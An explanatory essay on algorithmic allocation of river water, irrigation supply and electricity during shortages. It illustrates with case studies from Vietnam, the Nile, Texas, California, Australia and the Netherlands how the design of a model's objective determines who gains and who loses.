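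The authority can enter a trial value for each item and raise it until the allocation changes, so it doesn't need to know the exact value. For the wetland, the change happens at 2, so people need to decide whether a unit of water does at least as much good there as on a smallholder's field. They can discuss that without agreeing on the value of a heron. Some omissions can't be added to the existing model, so modellers need to compare different formulations of the same river problem.

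Outsiders with the skills and computing time can try these tests on RESOLVE, because the CPUC posted its code, inputs and tools for viewing results in January 2026 (CPUC, *2024-2027 IRP Cycle Events and Materials*). If an agency won't release a model, a claimant can ask the agency to run the tests and publish the tables. That should cost little once the model is working, and an agency that refuses ought to explain why. The tests cover only what a program would do with its data, so the agency still needs to audit what people actually receive.

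## Sharing rivers and irrigation water

A dam operator decides every day how much water to release, and the people who depend on the dam want water at different times. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) gives the example of a lake with gates at its outlet. Farmers downstream want the lake to fill over winter and spring so they can irrigate in summer. People on the shore want the level low enough to keep their houses dry. Storing more water for the farmers raises the risk of flooding on the shore.

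### From inflow to release

Reservoir models start from a water balance:

storage tomorrow = storage today + inflow − release − evaporation

Suppose the example basin has a dam that can hold 100 units. It holds 70 at the start of March, 25 flow in during the month and 3 evaporate. If the operator releases 20, the dam ends the month with 72. If 40 had flowed in and the operator had released nothing, the total would have been 107, so 7 units would have spilled regardless of demand.

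The model also needs water demand as an input. In *Delivering equity in low-carbon multisector infrastructure planning*, Ashraf, Basheer and colleagues (2025) calculate how much water each crop would use in Ghana's climate and subtract the rain. A crop that uses 6 millimetres a day and gets 2 from rain needs 4 from irrigation, or 40 cubic metres per hectare. If half the water leaks away before it reaches the roots, the canal has to supply 80. Demand calculated this way depends on what people have planted, so a farmer who switches to a crop that needs more water immediately has a larger claim.

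A release policy is a formula that turns what the operator can observe into a release. Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017), in *Rival framings*, built one for the four largest reservoirs on Vietnam's Red River, using the storage in each, the total inflow and the day of the year. The formula adds up eleven bell-shaped curves. With a single curve and a single reservoir, it would be:

release = weight × exp(−((storage − centre) ÷ radius)²)

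Storage and release are both measured on a scale from 0 to 1. With a weight of 1, a centre of 1 and a radius of 0.5, a full dam releases water at the maximum rate, a half-full dam at 37% of that rate and a dam one-fifth full at 8%. With a wider radius, the dam releases more water when it is low. The full Red River policy has 176 of these parameters. Farmers could not negotiate over them directly, so people have to compare what the policies do.

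Programs can also use forecasts, as California's INFORM does. Suppose the dam holds 90 units and 30 more are forecast to arrive this week. Releasing 20 now makes room for the flood, but if the storm misses, the irrigators have lost 20 units. If the operator waits and the storm comes, the town floods. Someone has to decide which mistake is worse before the program can use the forecast.

### A frontier instead of one best answer

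According to *Learning-based hierarchical control of water reservoir systems* (2020), the traditional approach turns a problem with several goals into a series of single-goal problems. The usual method is to assign a weight to each goal. A Pareto search keeps the goals separate and looks for the Pareto frontier, the set of policies where no goal can improve without another getting worse.

| Policy | Farm shortage, units | Worst flood, metres above the bank |
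|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3.0 |
| B | 9 | 1.8 |
| C | 12 | 2.0 |
| D | 14 | 1.5 |
| E | 20 | 1.0 |

Policy C is worse than B on both counts, so the search discards it. The other four are on the frontier. A program that minimised a weighted sum of the two columns would not find D with any weights, because D beats B only if a unit of shortage counts for less than 0.06 metres of flood, and beats E only if it counts for more than 0.083. Farmers and townspeople who saw only that program's results would miss D, which may well be the compromise they would accept.

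Quinn and colleagues searched for policies with an evolutionary algorithm. It simulates a batch of policies, keeps the ones that no other policy beats on every goal, combines and randomly alters their numbers, and repeats. The Red River search took about 2.1 million hours of processor time, so an irrigators' association that distrusted the result could hardly rerun it.

Identifying the efficient policies doesn't settle which one to adopt. In *Operationalising stability and fairness in transboundary water resource allocations*, a master's thesis, Sarva (2021) examined which efficient policies for the lower Susquehanna in the eastern United States would be acceptable to seven parties, including Baltimore, a nuclear plant and the environment. Every policy was stable if the parties would get nothing without an agreement, but none was stable if they could keep the existing arrangement, because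 they tended to prefer it.

Sarva also tried fallback bargaining, in which everyone starts with their first choice and then accepts their second, third and so on until one policy is acceptable to all. The resulting policy gave nobody their worst outcome. But the method assumes that the parties have equal power and will keep to the procedure, and a party that does well under the current rules has little reason to start bargaining.

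### Four versions of the Red River problem

The reservoirs on the Red River generate electricity, irrigate the delta and protect Hanoi, where dikes hold back water up to 13.4 metres. Keeping the reservoirs full produces more power because the water falls further, but it leaves less room to catch a flood. Irrigation conflicts only weakly with power generation and flood protection.

Quinn and colleagues kept the river, the dams and these three purposes the same, and wrote the optimisation problem in four ways.

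| Version | What the search tried to improve | Who did better | Who did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | The worst of fifty 20-year averages for each goal | Power producers | Hanoi, where several policies let a 100-year flood over the dikes |
| Near-worst year | The result that only 1% of 1,000 simulated years fall short of | Hanoi | Power producers |
| Average year | Average power, shortage and time above the first flood alarm, with the flood peak as in the near-worst version | Power producers, in an ordinary year | Hanoi, whose protection weakened when the river flows changed |
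| Average year with steady power | The same, plus less variation in power from year to year | Users who need a steady supply | Average power output, and Hanoi to a lesser degree |

Vietnam's agriculture ministry wanted cautious policies, especially about floods, and Quinn and colleagues designed the worst-case version (first row) to provide them. Its flood penalty rises extremely steeply once the water at Hanoi passes 11.25 metres. Surprisingly, the policies it produced kept the reservoirs fuller than those from any other version and did well on every measure of hydropower.

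Averaging partly explains this. Suppose one policy causes flood damage of 5 every year for 20 years, and another causes none for 19 years and 100 in the last. Both average 5, but only the second leads to a disastrous flood. The near-worst version avoids this problem by using the highest water level in each year and requiring the 100-year flood to stay below the top of the dikes.

The steep penalty also made the scores unreliable. When Quinn and colleagues retested the policies on a hundred times as many simulated river flows, nearly all of the worst-case scores got worse, and some policies that had looked poor on flooding now looked good. An official choosing from the original frontier would have been comparing policies using scores that depended partly on which flows happened to be simulated.

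In the simulations, flooding happens under the compromise policy from the worst-case version because the operators keep Hoa Binh, the last big reservoir above Hanoi on the main tributary, full for power and rely on a much smaller one to catch floods. The big reservoirs fill up and spill while the small one still has room. The compromise policy from the near-worst version releases water earlier and makes better use of all four reservoirs. The most protective policy from the near-worst version leads to fewer dangerous peaks, but it keeps the water at Hanoi above the first alarm level of 6 metres more often, which puts longer pressure on the dikes.

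Consultation did not prevent this mistake. Vietnam's flood-control committee had suggested the penalty function, and stakeholders had supplied its alarm levels. They described what they wanted well enough, but the optimisation still favoured hydropower. Quinn and colleagues propose writing several versions of the problem and scoring each version's policies by the others' goals. That last step alone would have revealed the trouble at Hanoi.

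Some older methods don't allow the comparison, so the choice of algorithm can determine which harms are counted. Dynamic programming, long a standard technique for reservoirs, needs goals that can be added up day by day, and it can't handle a problem that measures power by its average and floods by their extremes.

These results all come from simulations, and there is no record of how the ministry used them. The simulations also assume that the climate of 1960 to 2010 continues. In *Exploring how changing monsoonal dynamics and human pressures challenge multireservoir management*, Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2018) found that a stronger monsoon and greater variation between years make the conflicts worse. The model counts the delta's shortage as one total, so it can't show whether the same district goes dry each time.

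### Equality of what?

To account for which users get too little water, some researchers have made equality between users one of the program's goals, usually by having it minimise a Gini coefficient. They must first decide what to compare. Here are three ways to divide the example basin's 100 units.

| Sharing rule | Gini of units received | Gini of share of claim received |
|---|---|---|
| Strict seniority | 0.50 | 0.42 |
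| Proportional | 0.16 | 0 |
| Equal awards | 0 | 0.13 |

A program set to minimise the first column would choose equal awards, and one set to minimise the second would choose the proportional rule. Each result would be perfectly equal by the measure used to choose it. *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation* (2024) uses another measure of equality for a simulated group of villages. It counts the water available to each inhabitant, so a village of 25 people enters the calculation 25 times.

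Ashraf and colleagues include two Gini coefficients, which measure inequality, among the eight goals of a plan for Ghana's water and electricity in the 2030s. For irrigation, they compare the fraction of demand that each area receives. For electricity, they compare supply per person, because poor regions demand so little power that meeting their demand would be easy. Their baseline is the government's power plan. Their search for a better plan could change 170 variables, from the size of solar farms to the order in which irrigation schemes get water.

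One of the resulting plans reduced the irrigation Gini to zero, cut carbon emissions by 25%, raised crop yields by 1% and reduced inequality in electricity by 6%. It also cost $7.24 billion more than the baseline, mostly for renewable power and transmission lines. For irrigation alone, the order of priority among schemes had the biggest influence on equality. Changing that order requires no construction spending, but it takes water from the schemes that had top priority.

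The zero is less impressive than it sounds because the irrigation Gini compares only two areas, the north and the south. Data on where water is used were limited. If the north gets 60% of what it needs and the south 90%, the coefficient is 0.1, and it can't exceed 0.5 even if one area gets nothing. It is zero whenever both get the same percentage of what they need, even if that is only 40%. Villages at opposite ends of one canal could have very different harvests without affecting it. The plan is also a simulation that leaves out climate change.

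Drought makes equality harder to achieve. In *A transboundary water allocation strategy for the Aral Sea Basin*, another simulation, the Gini coefficient stayed below 0.29 in every scenario but rose when the rivers carried less water. The study compares this with 0.4, which it calls an international warning line. Relying on that line would be risky in the example basin, where a division of 28, 32, 28 and 12 units scores only 0.15 but the wetland dries out because it gets 12 units and needs 15.

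### Learned policies for dams and canals

Reinforcement learning could in principle replace the evolutionary search. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management*, Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues (2025) compared the two on a simulated Nile, where each policy sets monthly releases from four dams for 20 years. They scored each method by hypervolume. With two goals, this is the area between the frontier a method finds and a fixed bad outcome, and a larger value means better or more varied policies. The best reinforcement learning method reached 68% of the evolutionary search's score, and the other two reached about a tenth or less. The best method also produced 41 policies on average, compared with 327 for the evolutionary search, so negotiators would have fewer to choose from.

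The four goals are Egypt's irrigation, the water level at Egypt's High Aswan Dam, Sudan's irrigation and Ethiopia's hydropower. Ten countries depend on the Nile, but the other seven have no goal, and neither does the river's wildlife. A better algorithm would find a better frontier, but still only for the same three governments.

Canals pose a different problem because the water takes time to arrive. Check gates across the canal maintain the water level in each stretch, and turn-out gates let water into the farms. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Research on the coupled model of canal system optimization control*, point out that the two kinds of gate have to work together but that researchers have often studied them separately. In the usual control model, farms also take water at the downstream end of each stretch, which is wrong for most open canals. A controller could therefore keep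 the water level steady at that end while a farm halfway along the stretch gets too little water.

Learned controllers don't yet have an obvious advantage in ordinary conditions. *Backstepping-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Wide-Range Saint-Venant Canal Regulation* (2026) tested six of them in simulation. When the canal started close to the desired flow, a conventional controller's lasting error in water depth was about 150 times smaller than the best learned controller's, and its error in flow was about half as large. Learning may be more useful after a large disturbance. These errors describe conditions in the canal, so a district would still have to measure how much water each farm received.

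Huang (2025) proposes a learned system for scheduling irrigation and says that most such models have been used only in small experiments. Nobody can say which farmers such a system favours until a district runs one beside its old rota for several seasons.

### What changed on real canals

Better evidence about farmers comes from studies of simpler improvements. *Ex post impact assessment of Marwa rehabilitation on irrigation performance* compares improved and unimproved marwas, small Egyptian canals that carry water to the fields. The improved marwas, which engineers had lined and given a regulated supply, scored 0.93 on an index of how evenly they distributed water, compared with 0.68 for the unimproved ones. Farmers at the tail end of the improved marwas also had about 40% fewer delays.

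The tail-end farmers clearly gained, but it is harder to say who lost. If the canals carried no more water than before, either farmers near the head took less or not as much seeped into the ground. Less seepage may have hurt people whose wells depend on it. The comparison is also between different canals, and an agency may have improved the easier ones first.

A district that automates its gates could use similar measurements. *Soil moisture-based irrigation interval and irrigation performance evaluation*, a study in Ethiopia, measures the water delivered at the head, middle and tail of a canal as a percentage of what the crops there need, and counts anything above 100% as 100%. If the three sections get 120%, 90% and 50%, the plain average is 87%. The cap lowers it to 80%, because extra water at the head does not help the crops at the tail. The district should publish the three figures as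 well as the average.

Delivering water evenly doesn't guarantee that people benefit evenly. Sylla, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Irrigation and inequalities in the Senegal River Delta*, surveyed 326 households in one of Senegal's largest rice-growing areas and report that inequality between farmers has grown, with a minority cultivating much larger areas and earning more. A canal that gave every hectare there the same amount of water would get a perfect score for even delivery without narrowing that gap.

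### Farms, chip factories and saved water

In July 2026 Virginia Tech announced a model to help American policymakers manage competition for water between farms and semiconductor factories. *AI Model Helps Balance Water Needs For Farms And Semiconductor Growth* (Where the Food Comes From, 2026) reprints the university's release. The researchers analysed factories, irrigation and water stress in all 50 states. They describe the result as a causal model, which estimates the effects of a change such as adding a factory in Arizona. It produces "optimized recommendations" for each state.

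The release doesn't specify what the model optimises, how it weighs harvests against factories, or how well its predictions have matched any real change. The paper's abstract, as Cardinal News' *Tech Briefs* (2026) quotes it, describes an analysis of where factories are relative to water stress, drought risk and falling groundwater. That can show where trouble is likely, but predicting who would lose water if a new factory opened is much harder because it depends on who holds which rights. The release lists data on agriculture, hydrology, climate and industry, but not on law.

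The impact of water use depends on location. *Not All Water Consumption Is Equal* (2025) weights the water that Intel's factories consume by how scarce water is nearby. A site in Oregon uses the most, about 18 billion litres a year, but the Arizona factories have a much greater impact after this weighting. Even the Oregon site's use equals only about 0.5% of the Colorado River water that the Imperial Irrigation District has rights to. Factories are therefore likely to compete most with other users over a particular aquifer or city supply, where state-level recommendations may be too coarse. *Evaluating Aquifer Management Objectives against Socioeconomic Indicators* (2024) describes the same mismatch of scale in Mexico City, where agencies plan groundwater for the whole region while marginalised neighbourhoods live with sinking ground and a threatened supply.

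Feras Batarseh, who leads the Virginia Tech project, argues that farms could irrigate 10 or 20% more efficiently and leave more water for industry. He has a good case. Irrigation made up about 42% of American freshwater withdrawals in 2015, according to the US Geological Survey, so even a small percentage is a lot of water, and nobody would have to give up a crop. Some irrigation water is truly wasted, such as water that evaporates from bare soil or drains into a salty aquifer.

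But much of the water a farm "wastes" is already part of someone else's supply. Suppose again that half of the irrigators' 60 units drains back to the smallholders. The table shows two possible outcomes if the irrigators install better equipment.

| | Taken from the river | Used up by crops | Returns to the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Irrigators grow the same crops and sell the 12 units they save | 48 | 30 | 18 |
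| Irrigators keep the 12 units and four-fifths of their water now reaches crops | 60 | 48 | 12 |

In the first case, the smallholders lose the 12 units that the chip factory gets, unless the factory cleans its wastewater and returns it upstream of them. In the second, the irrigators get better harvests or plant more land, and the smallholders lose 18 units. In both cases, the irrigators could say they had become more efficient.

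This is common enough to be known as the paradox of irrigation efficiency. In a 2018 *Science* article with that title, the economist Quentin Grafton and colleagues concluded that more efficient irrigation rarely makes more water available to others. They recommended proper water accounts and a cap on extraction alongside the new equipment. If the irrigators may sell only water that their crops stop using, they have nothing to sell in the first case, because the crops still use 30.

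### Water that nobody measures

A meter on a canal gate records how much water a farm takes, but a rule about how much water crops use up requires a different measurement, which satellites can help provide. Evaporating water absorbs energy, so a well-watered field is cooler than a dry one. Many satellite models estimate the energy a field receives from the sun, subtract what warms the soil and air, and count the remainder as energy that evaporated water. If 15 megajoules reach a square metre in a day and 5 of them warm the soil and air, the other 10 can evaporate about 4 millimetres of water, or 40 cubic metres per hectare.

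The satellite method covers farms that have no meter, including those with unregistered wells. It doesn't show whether the water came from a canal, a well or recent rain, or who had a right to it. Researchers in Arizona have been checking OpenET, a set of models that use this method, on the ground. NIMSS's *WERA1022* reports that they began with a 103-acre alfalfa field and then added 35 acres of cotton. A vegetable plot smaller than one pixel is much harder to measure because the satellite blends it with neighboring land. The data include hardly any of the water used for washing, drinking or livestock.

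Rich countries have gaps of this kind too. *Irrigation Infrastructure and Modernization* (Jorgensen, Adkisson and colleagues, 2026) estimates basic facts about irrigation canals in the western United States that nobody had quantified before, and presents the results as approximations. Craig Ramseyer, a geographer quoted in Virginia Tech's *AI can predict and plan ahead for drought* (2026), argues that the data matter more than the AI.

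When the records leave people out, the proportional rule gives their group less water. Suppose 10 of the smallholders' 40 units go to families who pump from the canal without a permit, and the register shows only 30. The smallholders' share then drops from 25 units to 20, and the other three claimants divide the difference, although nobody has decided that these families should have less.

The missing water also affects the model's estimate of leakage. If 100 units enter a canal, the farms' meters record 85 and 5 evaporate, an engineer will probably enter the remaining 10 as leakage. A program that searches for low-cost ways to save water will then recommend lining the canal or enclosing it in a pipe. A pipe would stop the families' pumping completely, and the model would count the 10 units as saved. Before anyone approves such a project, somebody should check on site where the unexplained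 water goes and add the people using it to the register, with a range if they can't give an exact amount.

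## Deciding who gets power when the grid is short

A power grid has to match supply and demand within seconds, whereas a canal can run low for days before a crop dies. If demand stays too high, generators disconnect automatically to avoid damage, and a whole region can lose power. RESOLVE, California's planning model, is used to choose power plants years ahead. During a shortage, grid operators have to work with the plants and wires already in place and decide who loses power.

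The resource being shared depends on the decision. In an emergency, people share the output of the generators that are still running. On a sunny afternoon, houses with solar panels share voltage headroom, which is how far the voltage on their line can rise before it exceeds the permitted limit. Applicants for new connections share the capacity of lines and transformers, which overheat if they carry too much current.

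### Whom to cut off in an emergency

A utility that runs short of power usually uses rotating outages. It switches off some circuits for an hour or two, then restores them and switches off others. Each circuit is a line from a substation, and one line may supply thousands of homes. The utility can often switch a circuit only as a whole, so when it keeps the power on for a hospital, everyone else on that circuit keeps their power too.

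Suppose a city has ten circuits that each use 10 megawatts, and three of them supply a hospital, a fire station or a waterworks. During a shortage, outages rotate among the other seven.

| Shortage | Ordinary circuits off at any moment | Time each one spends without power |
|---|---|---|
| 20 megawatts | 2 of 7 | 29% |
| 60 megawatts | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| 70 megawatts | 7 of 7 | 100% |

Homes on the three protected circuits never lose power. If the critical buildings use only 2 megawatts on each of those circuits, and the utility installs switches that can keep just those buildings on, the neighbouring homes can take turns losing power too. In the 20-megawatt shortage, every home would be without power 21% of the time.

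In February 2021, a winter storm froze gas wells and power plants in Texas. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, ordered cuts of up to 20,000 megawatts. Some utilities had so few circuits without critical customers that they couldn't rotate the outages, so the same homes went without power for days. Some gas suppliers also lost power because nobody had registered them as critical, which reduced the fuel reaching power plants.

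Researchers disagree about who suffered most. *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm* covers Harris County, which includes most of Houston, and classifies 106 of the county's 786 census tracts as badly affected because very little activity took place there.

| Median across tracts | Badly affected tracts | Whole county |
|---|---|---|
| Household income | $40,853 | $56,429 |
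| Black residents | 20.4% | 12.0% |
| Hispanic residents | 43.6% | 38.0% |

The differences in income and in the share of Black residents are statistically stronger than the difference in the share of Hispanic residents. But in *Frozen Out in Texas* (2021), Carvallo, Hsu and colleagues used nighttime satellite images from across the state and found that race mattered a great deal and income very little. Areas with a high share of minority residents were more than four times as likely to lose power as mostly white areas.

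The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. A tract can go quiet because its residents have left for a relative's house, or stay bright because a shopping centre has its own generator. *Hurricane power outage burden lands unequally*, a satellite study of 30 Atlantic storms, warns that outdoor light doesn't show whether households have electricity. The two Texas studies also cover different areas, and income could matter in Houston without mattering statewide.

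Both studies found a racial gap, which is enough reason for a utility to check its own list of circuits. Neither study can show whether the gap came from the location of hospitals, the condition of the wires or someone's decision. The utilities' switching records, which show when each circuit went off and came back, would help. A regulator could require utilities to publish these records with the number of homes on each circuit.

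### Spreading the cuts over several days

Californian utilities also cut power on purpose when a live line might start a wildfire. They typically switch off every line whose risk exceeds a threshold. Different combinations of lines may reduce the risk by about the same amount but black out different towns, so a utility has some choice. Kody, West and Molzahn (2022), in *Sharing the Load*, built a program that chooses which lines to switch off one day at a time and tracks how much power each place has already lost.

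The program first finds the best balance between fire risk and lost power, without considering fairness. It then searches again and tries to reduce both the total loss of power and a measure of unfairness, while the lines left on may carry at most 5% more fire risk than in the first answer. Older losses count for less, with yesterday's weighted at 100%, those from the day before at 90%, and those from ten days ago at 39%.

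Kody and colleagues tried three measures of unfairness. One is the largest total loss at any one place. Another multiplies each new cut by the place's past losses. Cutting 10 megawatt-hours from a town that has already lost 30 scores 300, while cutting the same amount from a town that has lost 10 scores 100, so the program tends to cut power to the second town. The last measure is the gap between the places that have lost the most and the least.

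They tested the program on an invented network of 73 locations in the American Southwest, using real demand patterns and fire forecasts for ten days in June 2021. The table shows the results they chose to illustrate the differences.

| What the program considered | Demand it left unmet | Fire risk it removed |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness measure | 13.7% | 92.8% |
| Past losses | 14.7% | 92.5% |
| Gap between most and least, with a heavy weight on fairness | 43.7% | 92.5% |

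Engineers often object that fairness terms make a grid less reliable, and these results partly support that objection. Counting past losses spread the outages much more evenly, but it left another 1% of demand unmet, which raised customers' total losses by about 7%. A utility could reasonably accept that increase to stop the same towns from losing power day after day, but it would have no good defense for the result in the last row, where customers lost more than three times as much electricity.

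Kody and colleagues suspect that the program was cutting power to some places just to make their losses match everyone else's. For example, fire risk might force the utility to cut off a town that uses 50 megawatt-hours, while a second town could keep all its power. The program can close the gap in losses by cutting 50 megawatt-hours from the second town too, which doesn't help the first. A designer can catch this by checking whether the program could restore power anywhere without taking it from somewhere else.

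The choice of units is a problem here too, as it was with squared losses in the example basin. The program measures losses in energy, so a loss of 50 megawatt-hours counts the same for a city that hardly notices it as for a village left with no power. It also ignores who lives in each place. The test network has plenty of generators and spare routes for power, so shifting outages is easier than it might be on a real grid. When the researchers gave fairness more weight, the results became erratic, which they attribute mainly to planning only one day ahead.

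Speed is also a problem in a sudden emergency. *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (Fang, Wang and Ding, 2024) adds an equity indicator to a detailed model of power flow, but this kind of calculation can take too long when the grid is about to fail. In *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding*, Zhou, Severino and colleagues (2024) trained a program to predict which limits will constrain the solution, so that the remaining calculation takes milliseconds. They tested it on a toy network of three locations and a version of the test network Kody and colleagues used, so its performance on utilities' own lines is still unknown.

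### Cutting off data centres

Cutting off one large customer can keep the power on for many small ones. If a house draws 3 kilowatts on a freezing evening, disconnecting a 300-megawatt data centre frees enough power for 100,000 houses. Many data centres have backup generators, so they may be able to keep running.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025, requires big customers that connect directly to the high-voltage grid after 31 December 2025 to have equipment that lets the utility cut them off during forced outages. Critical industrial sites and critical gas facilities are exempt. A legislative committee's analysis of the bill describes the aim as making large users "share the load shed obligation", which is different from cutting them off first.

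The act goes further for new sites above a threshold, normally 75 megawatts, whose backup generators can meet at least half of their demand. Once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy, it may order these sites to run the generators or reduce their load. The act doesn't exempt them from emissions rules, which matters to people who live near diesel generators. A separate voluntary service pays large users to cut demand, with at least 24 hours' notice.

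In an early test, Texas regulators approved a data centre next to an existing wind farm in July 2026. The data centre must be able to drop its whole load within 30 minutes, by physically opening a breaker if necessary, according to Utility Dive. The law firm White & Case adds that the data centre gets no compensation for emergency cuts and can't join the paid programmes. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, must give it an hour's warning "when practicable".

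PJM, the grid operator for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., wanted to cut power to some large new users first when supply ran short. Its *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) covers new users of at least 50 megawatts that don't bring enough generation of their own. PJM would have told utilities to reduce these users' demand before it called on the customers it pays to cut back, and long before it blacked out any homes. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* reports that the affected users would have received half the penalty rate that applies to existing programmes during full emergencies.

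On 9 October 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected most of grid operator PJM's plan for connecting large power users. It found that the plan's curtailment rules intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). The decision left the matter largely to the states (SEJ, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*, 2026). It is also unclear whether PJM can turn such customers away. In March, FERC declined to establish that PJM may refuse service to large users it can't supply reliably (RTO Insider, *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads*, 2026).

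The case for PJM's order is that newcomers add to the shortage and can plan for cuts before they build. The order resembles strict seniority in river water rights. But it would treat two identical data centres on the same street differently because one opened a year earlier, even though both add equally to demand on a freezing night. A data centre might also store a hospital's records, so its size alone doesn't show how much harm a cut would do.

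FERC has been more receptive to customers who choose lower priority. It told PJM to offer large users sited beside generators a service that supplies them from the grid only when there is spare capacity and no emergency. In return, they avoid the charge for generating capacity, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. In June 2026 FERC also ordered regional grid operators to consider how to accommodate large users that can reduce demand when the grid is strained, according to White & Case. The operators filed their proposals on 16 November, so the rules may well change again.

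### Whose solar power to turn down

Solar panels can cause the opposite problem, with too much power in one place. When houses export electricity, current flows back along the line towards the transformer. This requires a higher voltage at the houses than at the transformer. The voltage increases with distance from the transformer, so the last house on the line reaches the upper voltage limit first.

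In Australia the upper limit on supply voltage is normally 253 volts. Suppose a transformer supplies a line at 235 volts, which leaves 18 volts of headroom, and three houses each have 5 kilowatts to export. Each kilowatt exported from the nearest house raises the voltage at the far end by 1 volt, from the middle house by 2 volts and from the last house by 3. If all three exported everything, the voltage there would rise by 30 volts.

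| Rule | Near house, kW | Middle house, kW | Far house, kW | Total, kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| Equal limits | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Largest product | 5 | 3.25 | 2.17 | 10.4 |

A kilowatt from the far house uses three times as much headroom as one from the near house. A program that maximises total exports therefore cuts the far house's exports first, even though its owner bought the same panels and may have paid the same price. Equal limits help that owner but reduce total exports by 18%. Maximising the product of the three houses' exports reduces the total by only about 5% and still more than doubles what the far house can sell.

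The far house can lose out even if nobody runs such a program. Many inverters, the devices that connect panels to the grid, automatically reduce their output when the voltage at the house gets too high, which happens most often at the end of the line. In *Fair consumer outcomes in the balance* (2021), Stringer and colleagues found that most Australian solar households lost little to automatic cut-outs, but a few lost much more.

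"Equal" also needs a definition when systems differ in size. An export limit of 3 kilowatts per house never affects someone with a 3-kilowatt system, but it cuts the maximum export of a neighbour with a 10-kilowatt system by 70%. If everyone may export the same percentage of their capacity, the neighbour with the larger roof and more money gets most of the available export capacity. The first approach is the equal-awards rule and the second is the proportional rule, with each house's solar capacity treated as its claim.

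A fixed limit has to be low enough for the worst hour of the year, while a flexible limit changes with conditions. If people on the example line run their air conditioners and the headroom grows to 24 volts, each house can export 4 kilowatts instead of 3.

The distributor SA Power Networks began a trial of flexible limits in South Australia in 2021. In congested areas, new solar customers could choose between a fixed limit of 1.5 kilowatts and a flexible one of up to 10. The company shared the spare capacity equally among the flexible customers in an area, so a house didn't get a lower limit just for being at the end of the line. Existing customers kept their old fixed limits, usually 5 kilowatts, and kept their advantage over the newcomers, who had to adjust around them.

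In Victoria, researchers on Project EDGE, a trial that involved Australia's market operator, compared equal export limits for every house with limits set to allow the largest total export. The choice depends partly on the utility's records. A program that maximises total export needs data on where each house connects to the line and how much its exports raise the voltage, and utilities often have poor maps of the wires in older streets. An equal limit is less efficient, but a customer can check it by comparing it with a neighbour's.

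### Who may connect to a full network

Dutch grid operators used to handle requests for capacity in the order they arrived. In many areas they now have no capacity left to give. Nearly 15,500 requests were waiting with regional operators at the end of June 2026, up from 15,154 six months earlier, according to Nieuws.nl's *Wachtlijsten stroomaansluiting bedrijven lopen op* (2026). Hauliers report waits of up to ten years.

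The Dutch regulator, ACM, first allowed operators to move socially important projects up the list in its *Besluit van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt van 12 april 2024* (2024). Several organisations appealed, including the passenger arm of the national railway, which argued that ACM had given too little weight to its interests. In March 2025 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal annulled the decision because, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, ACM had prepared it carelessly and justified it poorly. But the tribunal confirmed that ACM has the power to set priorities, and kept the existing order of priority in place until 1 January 2026 while ACM wrote a new one.

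ACM published a draft in June 2025, received 106 responses and adopted a new order that December. An activity qualified for priority only if leaving it without extra capacity would seriously endanger national security, key public services or society as a whole. It also had to serve a major public interest and have no realistic alternative elsewhere in the European Union. ACM's *Giving priority to projects that contribute to major social objectives remains possible* describes the resulting categories.

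| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Congestion softeners | Projects that immediately free capacity on the grid |
| Security | Hospitals, police, defence, emergency communications, wastewater |
| Basic needs | Housing, schools, public transport, telecommunications |

Public transport is one of the additions, so the railway's complaint apparently had some effect. ACM was wary of adding many others. If 80% of applicants had priority, a hospital would hardly move up the list. Within a category, first come, first served still seems to be the normal order, since the operators' association, Netbeheer Nederland (2025), discusses departures from it as a possible exception.

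In an invented example, 10 megawatts are available and applicants are listed in the order they applied. A battery charges when the line has room and discharges when the line is full, which frees another 2 megawatts for everyone else.

| Applicant | Capacity | First come, first served | Dutch order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Needs 4 | Connects | Connects |
| Haulage depot | Needs 5 | Connects | Waits |
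| School | Needs 1 | Connects | Connects |
| Hospital | Needs 3 | Waits | Connects |
| Battery | Frees 2 | Waits | Connects first |

Under the Dutch order, the battery raises the available capacity to 12 megawatts. The hospital and school together take 4 and the bakery takes another 4, which leaves the depot 1 megawatt short of the 5 it needs. The first category is easy to defend because letting the battery in early leaves no applicant worse off. Giving priority to the other two categories takes capacity from some applicants to serve others. The depot's owner applied before the hospital and could fairly complain that the rules changed while the company was waiting.

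Under first come, first served, anyone can check an application date, and no official has to compare a school with a bakery. But the rule rewards people who apply early for capacity they may never use. In Texas, S.B. 6 discourages such requests from the largest customers by requiring them to show that they control the site, disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state that might lead them to withdraw, and pay at least $100,000 for a first study. A data-centre company can easily afford that, but similar charges can burden smaller firms. In the Netherlands, a hauliers' association and ten other organisations have asked ACM to stop grid operators from demanding deposits for connections that are years away, according to Transport Online's *Transporteurs lopen tegen netcongestie aan* (2026).

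The Dutch operators also had a priority rule that wasn't in ACM's framework. They reserved capacity for future small users, so a new house could connect while a hospital waited. ACM objected that a customer's size has nothing to do with its social value, and allowed the practice to continue only until 1 July 2026. Just before the new rules took effect, operators received five times as many requests as a year earlier, according to Nieuws.nl's *Vlak voor ingaan nieuwe regels piek in aanvragen netaansluiting* (2026). An agency that announces a less generous rule months in advance should expect a similar rush and decide beforehand whether the early requests will count.

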